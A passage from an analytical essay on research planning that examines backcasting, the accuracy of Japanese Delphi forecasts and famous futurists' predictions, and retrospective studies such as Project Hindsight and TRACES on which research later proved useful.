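The plan will probably fail, even though every step looks fairly safe. The agency would need about a 96 per cent chance of success at each step to have an 80 per cent chance of completing the plan.

This changes how much the vision has to be worth. Assume that the whole plan costs no more than the vaccine and that a partly finished system has no value. To beat the vaccine's 52.5 points, the finished system must be worth more than 52.5 / 0.328, or about 160 points. If a partly finished system is worth 20 points on average, the threshold falls to about 119, because 0.328 × 119 + 0.672 × 20 is roughly 52.5. (These values are invented, like the rest of the example.)

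Early steps that are useful on their own are therefore preferable. Lovins gave the example of hot-water tanks in a neighbourhood heating system. They can take heat from a coal burner at first and from solar collectors later, and they still heat houses even if the collectors are never installed. By contrast, a network of pipes for captured carbon dioxide would be worth very little if carbon capture failed.

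Real steps are rarely independent. If all five depend on the same government support, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance of completing the plan could be as high as 80 per cent. If they compete for the same money, it could be far below 33 per cent. An analyst who multiplies the five probabilities without checking how the steps are connected may badly overestimate or underestimate the plan's chances.

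Defenders of backcasting can also reply that a good plan includes more than one way to complete each step. If a step has two independent methods, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, it fails only if both fail, so its chance of success rises to 96 per cent (1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96). Five such steps would all succeed about 82 per cent of the time. This is a strong argument for the variety of technologies that both Lovins and Bakkes wanted, although trying two methods for every step could nearly double the cost.

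### Other paths and unreachable goals

A path can reach a goal without being the best way to get there. The UK government's *Net Zero Society* (2023) examines different ways British society might change on the way to net zero emissions in 2050. The cost of the energy system depends on how society changes, and in some cases reaching the target could cost a smaller share of national income than missing it. Backcasters thus need a second criterion, usually cost, to choose among the paths they find. But CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on PATHWAYS, an EU research project, points out that modellers who look for the cheapest path pay little attention to institutional constraints. The cheapest path may therefore be one that no ministry can follow.

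There may also be other paths to the same goal. By 2020 no power station in the EU was capturing carbon on a commercial scale, so Europe had missed one of Bakkes's milestones. Yet its greenhouse gas emissions were more than 20 per cent below their 1990 level, as he had wanted. Carbon capture may still prove necessary for later, deeper cuts. But a step that analysts call necessary is often necessary only within the set of paths they considered, so they should say what would have to be true to reach the goal without it.

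The usual workshop format doesn't encourage people to look for such alternatives. In *Futures Thinking Backcasting*, a guide from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), participants choose a pathway and draw up an action plan for it. DPMC warns that people remain prone to optimism when they work backwards and that the method does not support divergent thinking. It advises officials to explore a range of futures in a separate exercise beforehand.

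In workshops on the future of Europe's fresh water, Kok and his colleagues (2011) went further and combined backcasting with scenarios of how the wider world might develop. Participants can then work backwards from one goal in several worlds and see which steps recur. A step that appears in all of them is a much better candidate for early funding than one that appears in a single plan. This answers the objection about single paths reasonably well, but it takes more of the participants' time and loses some of the simplicity that attracts governments to the method.

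Some goals may be out of reach on any path. Bakkes also wanted an 80 per cent cut in emissions from transport, where he expected rapid growth. This meant dividing the emissions projected for 2050 by almost 12, which implies that without new policies emissions would have reached nearly 2.4 times their 1990 level. He doubted that Europe could make this cut, since there was no historical evidence that a whole economy could reverse the growth of transport. If Europe failed, the energy sector would have to cut even more.

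An unreachable goal does less damage when partial success has value. Cutting emissions by 60 per cent when the goal was 80 still avoids some warming, so most of the steps keep some of their value, whereas half a bridge is useless. Backcasters can add that their last step is meant to expose impossible goals. In the Zealand study, the calculation ruled out a fully local renewable supply without energy savings. That safeguard works better for physical limits than for political ones, which analysts can seldom calculate.

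Holmberg and Robert (2000) argue in *Backcasting* that the method is especially helpful when problems are complex and present trends are part of the problem. This seems right, since a planner who only projects the current growth in road traffic will not find ways for a city to have less of it. But the argument supports backcasting only as a way to find options. To decide how much to spend on each option, a government still has to ask how likely it is to work and what it would achieve if the rest of the plan failed.

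### Has backcasting changed decisions?

The federal energy research agency whose plans Lovins had criticised had three groups of consultants review his article, and a congressional committee reprinted it in its hearing record. Lovins later wrote that the article reframed the energy problem when policymakers had run out of ideas. But 2025 has passed and the United States still gets most of its energy from fossil fuels, so fifty years of discussion did not bring the country to his end point. This does not refute Lovins, because he described what the country could choose rather than forecasting what it would do.

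The most careful evaluation concerns the Dutch participatory projects. In *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (2007), Quist followed up several of them seven to ten years after they ended, which nobody had done systematically before. In *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (2011), Quist, Thissen and Vergragt describe the projects' influence as moving "from vision to niche". A niche is a small setting where people can develop a new product or practice sheltered from ordinary competition. These effects are real, and perhaps as much as a workshop can achieve, but they are much smaller than a change in national policy. Quist and Vergragt also helped develop the method they evaluated, and their follow-up cannot show what the same companies and researchers would have done without backcasting.

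European institutions continue to commission such work. According to the news site RegFollower, the European Environment Agency published a study in April 2025 on how food, transport, buildings and energy could become sustainable by 2050. The study drew on seven online workshops and considered how tax policy could help. It is too early to know whether any government will change a tax in response.

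Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026), in *Walking together by asking questions*, reviewed 118 publications on backcasting and on prefiguration, the practice of living now by the rules of the society one wants. They compared ideas and did not measure effects on policy. They see a gap in backcasting between knowing what to do and doing it, and suggest that its users borrow from groups such as eco-villages, which put parts of their vision into practice immediately. Trying some steps early could also provide useful evidence. Residents of a village can find out within a few years whether they are willing to share cars or eat less meat, and a government could learn from the result before building a national plan on it. A continental power grid cannot be tested this way, so its backers have to commit much of the money before they know whether the later steps will follow.

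## How accurate are forecasts made ten or more years ahead?

Backcasters and governments that rank research by its expected use both rely on long-range forecasts, but few have checked how earlier forecasts turned out. The main exception is Japan, where later experts have assessed the forecasts in the country's Delphi surveys.

### The Japanese record

For the ninth Delphi survey, in 2009, NISTEP set up twelve expert panels, which also judged the first five surveys, dating from 1971 to 1992 and containing 4,320 topics. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that the panels classed each topic as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. The *realisation rate*, the share of topics fully or partly realised, was around 70 per cent.

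The panels called a topic "partly realised" when some of its content had come about, or when it had come about from some points of view but not others. The *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, by the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, gives separate figures for full and partial success about twenty years after each survey. Judging by those figures, most of the 70 per cent was probably only partly realised.

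| Survey | Year of judgement | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The combined rate ranges from 64 to 84 per cent, but full realisation never exceeds 28 per cent and drops with every survey. Some of the drop probably reflects harder topics rather than worse forecasters. Topics that respondents expected to be realised relatively soon made up 24 per cent of the first survey and less than 2 per cent of the fifth. Topics about a technology's widespread use rose from 19 to 27 per cent. The institute notes that these depend on social conditions and are hard to judge, so judges often choose "partly". The surveys also look up to thirty years ahead, but the judges assessed them after twenty,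 so some topics were not yet due.

Yokoo reports that the share of fully realised topics grows as a survey ages, but the unrealised share, 30 per cent, hardly shrinks. She suggests that the unrealised topics were either out of reach for decades or had lost their purpose.

The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) extended the assessment to the sixth and seventh surveys and reassessed 147 topics from the fifth that the 2009 panels had marked as unrealised. The institute's staff first looked for evidence on all 1,596 topics in press releases and news reports. They referred the topics they could not settle to a network of experts, then asked people with experience of planning such surveys for a final judgement. The realisation rate was again about 70 per cent. This makes it less likely that the earlier figure was peculiar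 to one set of panels, although people who have helped to plan such surveys may judge them leniently.

### Which topics came true

Forecasters did better in information and communications technology, where a high share of topics were judged fully realised in 2009, than in transport and energy, where realisation rates were low. In 1971, experts expected a worldwide network for booking travel and hotel rooms, probably in 1980. The surveys listed many of the services the internet now carries, though the experts did not foresee it by name.

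The evidence on the life sciences is less consistent. Physics World's *Living with foresight* reports that more than two-thirds of the first survey's forecasts about telecommunications and agriculture were correct, but only a quarter of those about energy and the life sciences. Yokoo, who counts partial successes across five surveys, places the life sciences among the more accurately forecast fields. Biologists may have since achieved what the early surveys forecast, or partial success may be easy to find in a topic such as explaining how the brain produces emotion.

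The reasons for failure also differed by field. Technical problems were the most common overall, and the panels cited them for more than 75 per cent of the unrealised topics in medicine and health care. Cost mattered more in energy, transport and construction. In communications and electronics, another technology often took the place of the expected one. The fifth survey, for example, forecast that a network based on ISDN, a standard for digital telephone lines, would cover almost every country by 2004, but other technology met the need first.

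A funder has reason to respond differently to each kind of failure. A laboratory that worked on international data networks because of the ISDN forecast would have chosen a good field, even if it had to change its equipment, but one that worked on a topic nobody turned out to need would have gained little. According to Yokoo, topics that failed for lack of need tended to have low importance scores from the start, so the original ratings were somewhat informative. But they were far from reliable, since the Institute for Future Engineering found that many of the topics rated more important in the first survey had not come true.

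### What a realisation rate leaves out

A realisation rate of 70 per cent overstates how useful experts' forecasts are for choosing which projects to fund, partly because it ignores dates. The 2009 panels did not compare expected and actual years because they often could not say exactly when a topic had been realised. A vaccine that arrives fifteen years late still counts as a success, even though an agency that needed it for an epidemic would consider it a failure.

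Some forecast dates moved later from one survey to the next. In 1977, experts expected practical ways to stop cancer from spreading through the body by 1993, 16 years ahead. In the 1982 survey the date was 1999 or 2003, depending on which group of experts answered, and in 1992 it was 2007 or 2011. In the ninth survey, in 2009, experts expected a drug by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032, 23 years ahead.

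Other developments came early. Respondents to the sixth survey expected the cloning of farm animals from body cells in 2015. They answered just before February 1997, when scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep in this way. The fifth survey contained 46 life science topics that experts expected after 2010, and the panels judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. Yokoo thinks experts may simply assume that research in these fields takes a long time. She also blames the use of medians, which hide the views of the few who see a breakthrough coming.

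These early successes also show how generous partial credit can be. The panels identified thirteen topics from the fifth survey that had come about more than five years early, but rated all thirteen as only partly realised. One was artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process. Another was a combined human effort that would help balance the Earth's heat budget, which the panels considered partly achieved by 2009.

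An agency that treats partial success as full success can badly misjudge a project. Suppose the health agency's vaccine is worth 100 points in the forecast epidemic if it works fully, 40 if it works in part and 5 if it fails. If the agency reads a 70 per cent realisation rate as a 0.7 chance of full success, it values the vaccine at 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 5 = 71.5 points in that epidemic. If it instead assumes a 0.2 chance of full success and a 0.5 chance of partial success, which is close to the rates for the third survey, the value is 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 5 = 41.5. (The agency would have to make the same correction for the platform before comparing the two.)

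Experts also choose the topics they forecast, and a cautious panel could raise its success rate by listing developments that were already close. But Yokoo reasonably points out that survey planners sometimes include rival technologies to explore different directions, and these cannot all succeed, so a perfect score was never possible. Some topics may have come true because the survey led ministries or companies to fund them, which would show the survey's influence rather than the experts' foresight.

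### Why old forecasts teach so little

Other collections of old forecasts have similar problems. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how far a funder should trust forecasts of ten years or more. He worked for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an American grantmaker whose staff make such forecasts when deciding on grants. He looked for studies that had checked large numbers of old forecasts and commissioned another himself, but mainly found that he could learn little of value from any of them.

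Many forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to judge. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the true figure, but they gave different numbers, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

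Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. A person whose forecasts come true half the time did well if they gave each one a 50 per cent chance, but badly if they gave each one 90 per cent. The Japanese surveys report a median date for each topic, but they also omit the probability that it will come true at all.

A high score is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because a forecaster can get one by predicting only what everyone expects. Researchers would need to know how well a simpler method, such as extending the existing trend or polling educated people outside the field, would have done on the same questions. Nobody seems to have asked outsiders in 1971 to predict dates for the Japanese topics, so the experts may have added a great deal to common knowledge or almost nothing.

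Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had little reason to try hard, because most organisers had no plan to check the results. Even where one method did better than another, the studies were rarely designed to show why. A funder who wanted to copy the successful forecasters would not know whether they did well because of their training, their methods or the easy questions they chose.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems in the research for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts precise questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the share of a country's budget spent on defence would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he could compare their answers with random guessing. People often cite his result that accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead. Muehlhauser looked at the scores and found a smaller decline than he had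 expected. Most of Tetlock's "long-term" forecasts covered only three to five years, because few of the ten-year questions and none of the 25-year ones had fallen due by the time of the book.

Tetlock has written that there is no evidence anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and some lucky guesses. In 2005 there was little evidence either way. His questions may also be harder than some that research funders face. Which party wins a majority two elections from now depends on many small events, while the price of a technology may follow a steady trend for decades. Muehlhauser makes this point about his employer's grants, some of which rest on long-run trends, but he admits that others depend on events that have never happened before. His answer was for staff to keep making forecasts with probabilities attached and score them later. This is sensible,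 but the first results will take at least ten years.

### Two verdicts on famous futurists

In 2022, two writers tried to settle the question by marking predictions that well-known people had made decades earlier. They reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that such predictions usually fail. He asked a small research firm, Arb Research, to check predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories, and he wanted to avoid picking people who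 were famous for having been right.

Arb collected about a third of the three men's non-fiction and ignored the fiction. It marked each prediction as right or wrong, with a third category for ambiguous cases and near misses, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend pointed to it). The table covers predictions made at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky calculated the share of correct predictions without the ambiguous cases and near misses, while the stricter share counts them as wrong.

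| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right (Karnofsky) | Share right (stricter) | Share right, difficult predictions (Karnofsky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Karnofsky considered Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear standard for a good score, and there are only about twenty difficult predictions for each writer. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's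 dated predictions. As in the Japanese record, a prediction could count as right even if nobody could have used it to plan.

Dan Luu, a programmer, gave a much harsher verdict a few months later in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and marked their predictions strictly as written. He left out statements that something "may" happen, because nothing could prove them wrong. Only three of the futurists had made enough clear predictions that had fallen due for him to give a meaningful percentage:

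- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting ever faster technological progress, scored 7 per cent;
- Michio Kaku, a physicist and broadcaster, scored 3 per cent on roughly the first half of one book;
- Patrick Dixon, who writes for business readers, scored 10 per cent.

Luu attributes the futurists' failures to a habit of applying one big idea to every subject without knowing the subject well. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. According to Luu, American life expectancy was then rising by only about 0.2 years annually. Luu contrasts the futurists with people who knew their field closely, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his 2004 predictions about computing right. But Luu picked these better forecasters from memory, and Yegge was mostly looking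 five to ten years ahead, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Luu and Karnofsky both assess Kurzweil's predictions, and their disagreement shows how much the results depend on how the predictions are marked. One of Kurzweil's business partners claimed that 86 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions came true, citing a list on Wikipedia. Luu marked the same list and accepted 4 of 59. Karnofsky relied on volunteers who had rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, and he reports that 52 per cent of the predictions were flatly false. By Luu's reading, 12 per cent were plainly true in Karnofsky's source, but that figure pools all the individual ratings even though the volunteers had rated different predictions. When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, 3 of 105 came out as true.

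Luu is right that adding up the ratings is a poor method, but averaging them is also biased. If most volunteers call a prediction true and a few call it false, the average lands in the middle, so few predictions can come out as plainly true or plainly false. By Luu's averages, 32 of the 105 predictions (about 30 per cent) were false, compared with 52 per cent in Karnofsky's account. Neither method makes Kurzweil look reliable, and Karnofsky describes the record as between "mediocre" and "fine".

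Luu also objects to Arb's marking of the science fiction writers. He thinks near misses should count as misses, and that many of the statements Arb marked as right were not predictions. One was a series of questions about whether computers might make sport too predictable. But near misses explain little of the gap. Even on the stricter count in the table, Asimov and Clarke score 35 and 40 per cent, and Luu accepts all three writers would still do much better than his futurists. The choice of people probably matters more. Kurzweil and Kaku became known as futurists partly through bold claims, while Clarke often predicted that progress would be undramatic.

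Other results suggest that middling accuracy is common. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, the early scenario writers, included 100 technology forecasts in their book *The Year 2000*. Open Philanthropy describes how eight experts later scored them on a five-point scale, and Karnofsky puts their accuracy at about 45 per cent. Muehlhauser took the two men to be 90 to 95 per cent sure and called them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that overconfidence is a separate fault from having nothing useful to say. The distinction matters to a funder, who can correct for overconfidence but not for a forecaster whose successes are unrelated to what he says. If events that a forecaster called 95 per cent likely have usually happened 45 per cent of the time, the funder can put 0.45 into the payoff table.

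Both writers care about the dispute because it bears on AI. Karnofsky argues that recent forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world radically, deserve more trust than Asimov's because his colleagues spent thousands of hours on them, considered counterarguments and stated probabilities. Luu replies that such care cannot make up for basing the calculation on a guess. In one report that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 34 per cent if computing power stopped getting cheaper and 88 per cent if it became free. The result thus depended mostly on a single estimate, and Luu says nobody with deep knowledge of computer chips had made it.

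This is a serious criticism of any single figure from the report, such as its 80 per cent chance by 2100. It is less damaging to the report as a guide to further research, since it identifies the price of computing as the thing to study. The old predictions that Karnofsky and Luu scored cannot settle the matter, because none of the people who made them had used the report's method. Their scores show how well casual or bold prediction does, but give little evidence about whether the extra work helps.

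### Accuracy and the ranking of options

A funder uses a forecast to rank options, so an error does harm only if it changes the ranking. A forecast can be wrong in detail and still rank the options correctly. Suppose the health agency's experts expect an epidemic from the forecast virus family in year 12. It comes in year 17 and is a fifth milder than they said. A strict judge would mark the forecast as wrong. But the vaccine takes eight years to develop, so it is ready in time, and the payoffs of the vaccine, the platform and basic immunology shrink from 100, 60 and 30 to 80, 48 and 24. The vaccine was still the best choice. (An error of five years in the other direction would have been much worse, because an epidemic in year 7 would have arrived before either the vaccine or the platform was ready.)

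An agency can also rank its options wrongly by relying on a forecast that is right in outline. Suppose a virus from the predicted family causes the epidemic in the predicted year, but the virus has changed and the vaccine protects people only half as well as its designers expected. The vaccine is then worth 50 points, while the platform is still worth 60 because its users can make a new vaccine from the virus that appeared. A panel would mark the forecast as fully realised, but an agency that relied on it to fund the vaccine would have chosen the worse project.

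Dixon's record includes a real example of this second kind. Luu credits him with getting the falling cost of telephone lines roughly right, but Dixon concluded that households would have many lines by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread. A telephone company that accepted his forecast could have invested in the wrong equipment despite having the price trend roughly right.

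The agency can work out in advance how large an error in the probabilities would change its ranking. With the original payoffs, moving a probability of 0.1 from the forecast family to another family was enough to put the platform ahead, and the ranking changes when the probability of the forecast epidemic falls to about 0.42. If the experts have instead underestimated the chance of no epidemic, the vaccine stays ahead until that probability falls to about 0.33, so the same error of 0.1 does not change the decision. The agency would therefore do better to ask how likely a different virus is before paying for a more exact forecast of the expected one.

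## Could the research that later proved useful have been picked in advance?

Even if a health agency knew which virus would cause the next epidemic, it would still have to guess which research would lead to a vaccine. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge, because anyone who could would already have it. Foresight programmes can only ask experts for their best guess. In the 1960s American officials instead took products that already worked, traced them back to the research behind them, and asked who had paid for that research and why.

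### Twenty weapons and 710 events

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963. Critics wondered whether it could save money by relying on research that NASA and other agencies were paying for anyway. In 1965 the department's research director ordered a full study of what the spending had achieved, and the final report is the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969). Teams of military and civilian scientists examined 20 recent weapons and pieces of equipment, among them the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. They usually worked as follows:

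1. They compared each system with the one it had replaced and looked for science or technology that the earlier designers had not used.
2. They asked the engineers who had used each new item where they got it, which led to a document or a person.
3. They put the same question to that source, and went on until they reached whoever had the idea first.
4. They recorded each advance on the way as an "event", meaning a new idea together with the work that first tested it.

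In the six months from October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, researchers at Johns Hopkins University worked out how to find a satellite's orbit in a single pass from the shift in frequency of its radio signal. This work is part of the history of the navigation satellite, and before that October there had been no satellite signal to measure.

The teams documented 710 events. Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight* (*Science*, 1967) reported that only about 10 per cent of the innovations had existed when engineers designed the earlier systems. The new weapons were better because their designers had combined many advances, few of which mattered much alone. Sherwin and Isenson classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent, about two of the 710, came from undirected science, which is research done to extend knowledge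 rather than to solve an assigned problem. A recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95 per cent of the events.

These figures had political effects. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, describe how commissioned research came into fashion in the United States and quote President Lyndon Johnson saying in 1966 that it was time "to zero in on the targets".

Recognising a need is much easier than knowing which research will meet it, so the 95 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems that the Pentagon had picked useful research in advance. The same investigation found that officials had been assured, before work began on the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 aircraft, that the necessary knowledge already existed. The dates of the events showed that it did not. For Lance, 41 per cent of the events came after development had started, and for Minuteman II the figure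 was 60 per cent. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering blamed designers who had extrapolated too optimistically from their own experience. If engineers about to build a missile could not list the research they would need, a committee choosing projects for use in twenty years can hardly expect to do better.

The method also left out most of the undirected science that might have contributed. The teams counted only research done after the end of the Second World War. Results from directed basic research took a median of nine years to enter the design of a weapon, while results from undirected research could take 20 years or more. For a missile that entered service in 1960, the teams therefore counted only about 15 years of research, too short a period for most undirected work to reach the design.

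The project left out still more science because it started from the differences between a new weapon and its predecessor, which excluded anything that both sets of designers had used. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, acknowledged this, writing that a count of every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in the 20 systems would far exceed the number of recent events. Engineers had learned these laws at university, and he thought the training of scientists and engineers was the largest benefit of undirected research. The project also gave each event the same weight, so the transistor, which changed all of electronics, could count for no more than a better launcher part.

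### Five civilian innovations

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the undirected research in American universities, had an obvious interest in a different answer. It commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. *TRACES* followed five innovations back without a cut-off date: magnetic ferrites (compounds used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for trapping reactive molecules in frozen gas).

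The researchers divided the events into three classes. Non-mission research sought knowledge without special regard to its use, mission-oriented research served a specific application, and development produced a prototype or a design for the market. About 70 per cent of the events were non-mission research, and these events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

The history of ferrites starts with work on crystal chemistry in 1895 and continues, with gaps of many years, through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism. Most of the events fall in the 1930s, and the first commercial use in computers came in the early 1950s. Nobody who paid for crystal chemistry in 1895 could have justified it by its value to computer memory, and even in the 1930s doing so would have taken extraordinary foresight.

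### How both studies can be right

Part of the difference between 0.3 and 70 per cent comes from the length of history that each group examined, and the TRACES figures can be used to estimate how much. Of the non-mission events, 30 per cent happened at least 30 years before the innovation, 70 per cent at least 20 years before and 85 per cent at least 10 years before. The table applies these figures to 100 typical events, 70 of them non-mission, to show the effect of counting only the most recent ones. It includes all 30 of the other events as recent enough to count, although some were older, so the shares in the last column are minimum figures.

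| Period counted | Non-mission events counted | Minimum non-mission share |
|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 70 | 70% |
| Last 30 years | 49 | 62% |
| Last 20 years | 21 | 41% |
| Last 10 years | 10.5 | 26% |

A cut-off like the Pentagon's would have reduced the share considerably but still left at least a quarter. The rest of the gap must come from how the cases were chosen and how an event was defined.

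The Pentagon's teams studied improvements to existing kinds of weapon, whereas the TRACES researchers studied new kinds of product and stopped when each one first appeared. The TRACES researchers would therefore have left out the later engineering that made video recorders cheap and reliable, which is almost the only kind of work the Pentagon's teams would have counted. Two of the five TRACES cases, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are also tools that scientists made largely for their own use, so we would expect them to have a long history in pure science. An event in the Pentagon study had to involve the test of a new idea, while each TRACES team classified its own events under looser definitions. A chemist's work on a magnetic material might therefore count as technology in one study and as non-mission research in the other.

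A ministry that wants a better missile in ten years would be right to learn from the weapons study and fund work on known problems. The TRACES evidence is more relevant to a government that hopes for products nobody can yet describe. But it does little to help that government choose between fields, since crystal chemistry was included only because it had led to ferrites.

### The evidence from medicine

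Two American medical researchers, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, doubted that lessons from weapons applied to medicine, and in 1976 they published a study of their field in *Science*. According to Grant and colleagues, Comroe and Dripps asked some 40 physicians to name the most important advances in treating the heart and lungs, then had another 40 to 50 specialists vote on the list. The ten advances chosen included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. With the help of consultants, the two researchers then listed 137 bodies of knowledge the advances had depended on, looked through about 4,000 articles, and picked out 529 as essential.

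Comroe and Dripps reported that 41 per cent of these key articles were not clinically oriented, meaning that their authors had shown no interest in any human disease. They classed 62 per cent as basic research, meaning that the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect. A doctor's study of why a drug lowered her patients' blood pressure would be both basic and clinically oriented. Since 62 per cent of the articles were basic and only 41 per cent were not clinically oriented, at least 21 per cent must have been both. The 62 per cent figure therefore does not measure research without a practical aim, although research funders have often cited it as evidence for such research.

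The 41 per cent figure is more useful to a funder. If it is right, an agency that had supported only research with a stated medical purpose would have rejected the research behind about two in every five of the articles that later proved essential, and funded the other three. Admirers of the study usually don't mention that choosing by purpose would have done this well.

Whether the figure is right is another matter. Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and had to give up. Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose the physicians, how they counted the votes or how they narrowed 4,000 articles to a few hundred. When they sent lists of articles to outside reviewers, the reviewers picked an average of 8.4 key articles per list where the two of them had picked 6.7. (The Pentagon's method was more reliable in this respect. When two teams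 studied the same torpedo separately, the larger set of events included about 90 per cent of the smaller one.)

The deeper difficulty was deciding what counts as essential. Doctors had known for some time that steroids given before a premature birth help the baby's lungs mature, but the treatment became widespread only after researchers combined the results of several trials. The statistical method for combining them was therefore arguably essential too. Historians who count statistics could end up including engineering and most of mathematics, while a stricter definition reduces every advance to the same path from laboratory to animals to patients.

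Grant and colleagues concluded that the original study was not repeatable, reliable or valid, and they tried another method. They surveyed medical staff to choose five advances in newborn care, collected recent articles on each, and traced the references back, keeping the most cited 5 per cent at each step. About 17 years back, only 2 to 21 per cent of the research was basic. They rightly warn against reading too much into this. Doctors tend to cite recent clinical trials and seldom cite discoveries that have long been in textbooks. The method also went back only about 17 years, and the TRACES researchers found most of their undirected research earlier than that.

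British research councils raised the share of their civil spending that went to basic research from 42 per cent in 1991–92 to 61 per cent in 1998–99. Grant and colleagues say that people often used the 1976 study's arguments to support such increases, but they do not claim that the study caused this one.

### What the successes leave out

All these investigators started from something that worked, so they could say what share of the useful research was of a certain kind. A funder needs to know what share of that kind of research turns out useful, which can be very different. Suppose the health agency looks back at 200 old projects, 180 aimed at a particular disease and 20 in basic immunology. Thirty of them later contributed to a vaccine, 27 from the first group and 3 from the second. Someone who traced the vaccines back would report that 90 per cent of the useful research had been aimed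 at a disease. But 27 out of 180 and 3 out of 20 are both 15 per cent, so the two kinds of project were equally likely to prove useful.

There is a similar pattern in the Pentagon's data. Industry, universities and the military's own laboratories each produced events almost exactly in proportion to the resources they received, so none was noticeably more productive. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering admitted that it had no control group and had not looked into failures, partly because they are hard to define. The Navaho missile never entered service, so an official who judged the research by that missile would have called it a waste, but the work was a very rich source of technology for other weapons.

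Even if the agency knew the success rates, it would not know what a different choice would have produced. If it had funded 40 immunology projects instead of 20, the extra ones might have been weaker, or one of them might have led to a family of vaccines.

Hindsight also distorts people's judgement. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) describes an experiment in which people who were told how an episode had ended thought that ending had been more likely than people who were not told did. They also changed their minds about which facts had been relevant, and both effects appeared even when the reported ending was false. An expert who knows that an article led to open-heart surgery is therefore a poor judge of how promising it looked when it came out.

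### Following research forwards

Investigators can avoid some of these problems by starting with a set of old research projects, chosen before anyone knows which succeeded, and finding out what became of them. An early attempt followed the work of one diabetes researcher, George Alberti. According to Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003), 799 later papers cited the 29 papers he published in 1981, and 12,891 more cited those. The investigators also asked experts to rate the papers and interviewed leading scientists, and each technique gave a different result. Together, the results suggested that basic research could lead to clinical advances, often through small, incremental contributions.

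Later researchers used computers to follow far larger sets of projects. *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) examined about 365,000 grants awarded over 27 years by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. About 10 per cent of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30 per cent produced an article that a patent later cited. Basic and applied grants did not differ systematically in their chance of producing such an article. This is much better evidence than any of the backward studies could offer, because it includes the 70 per cent of grants that produced no article cited by a patent. It counts against favouring either basic or applied work when choosing which medical research to fund.

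In *The dual frontier* (2017), Ahmadpour and Jones counted the citations needed to get from a research article to a patent, using 32 million articles from all fields and 4.8 million American patents. If a patent cites the article, the distance is one; if a patent cites a second article that cites the first, it is two. Eighty per cent of articles that had been cited at least once were connected to a later patent, and 61 per cent of patents were connected to an earlier article. The typical distance was two to four citations.

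The 80 per cent is not the share of research that proves useful. An inventor may cite an article only to describe the background, and an article three steps removed from a patent may have contributed almost nothing to it. Most patents are also worth little. A funder could not use such a figure to choose projects, because so much research qualifies.

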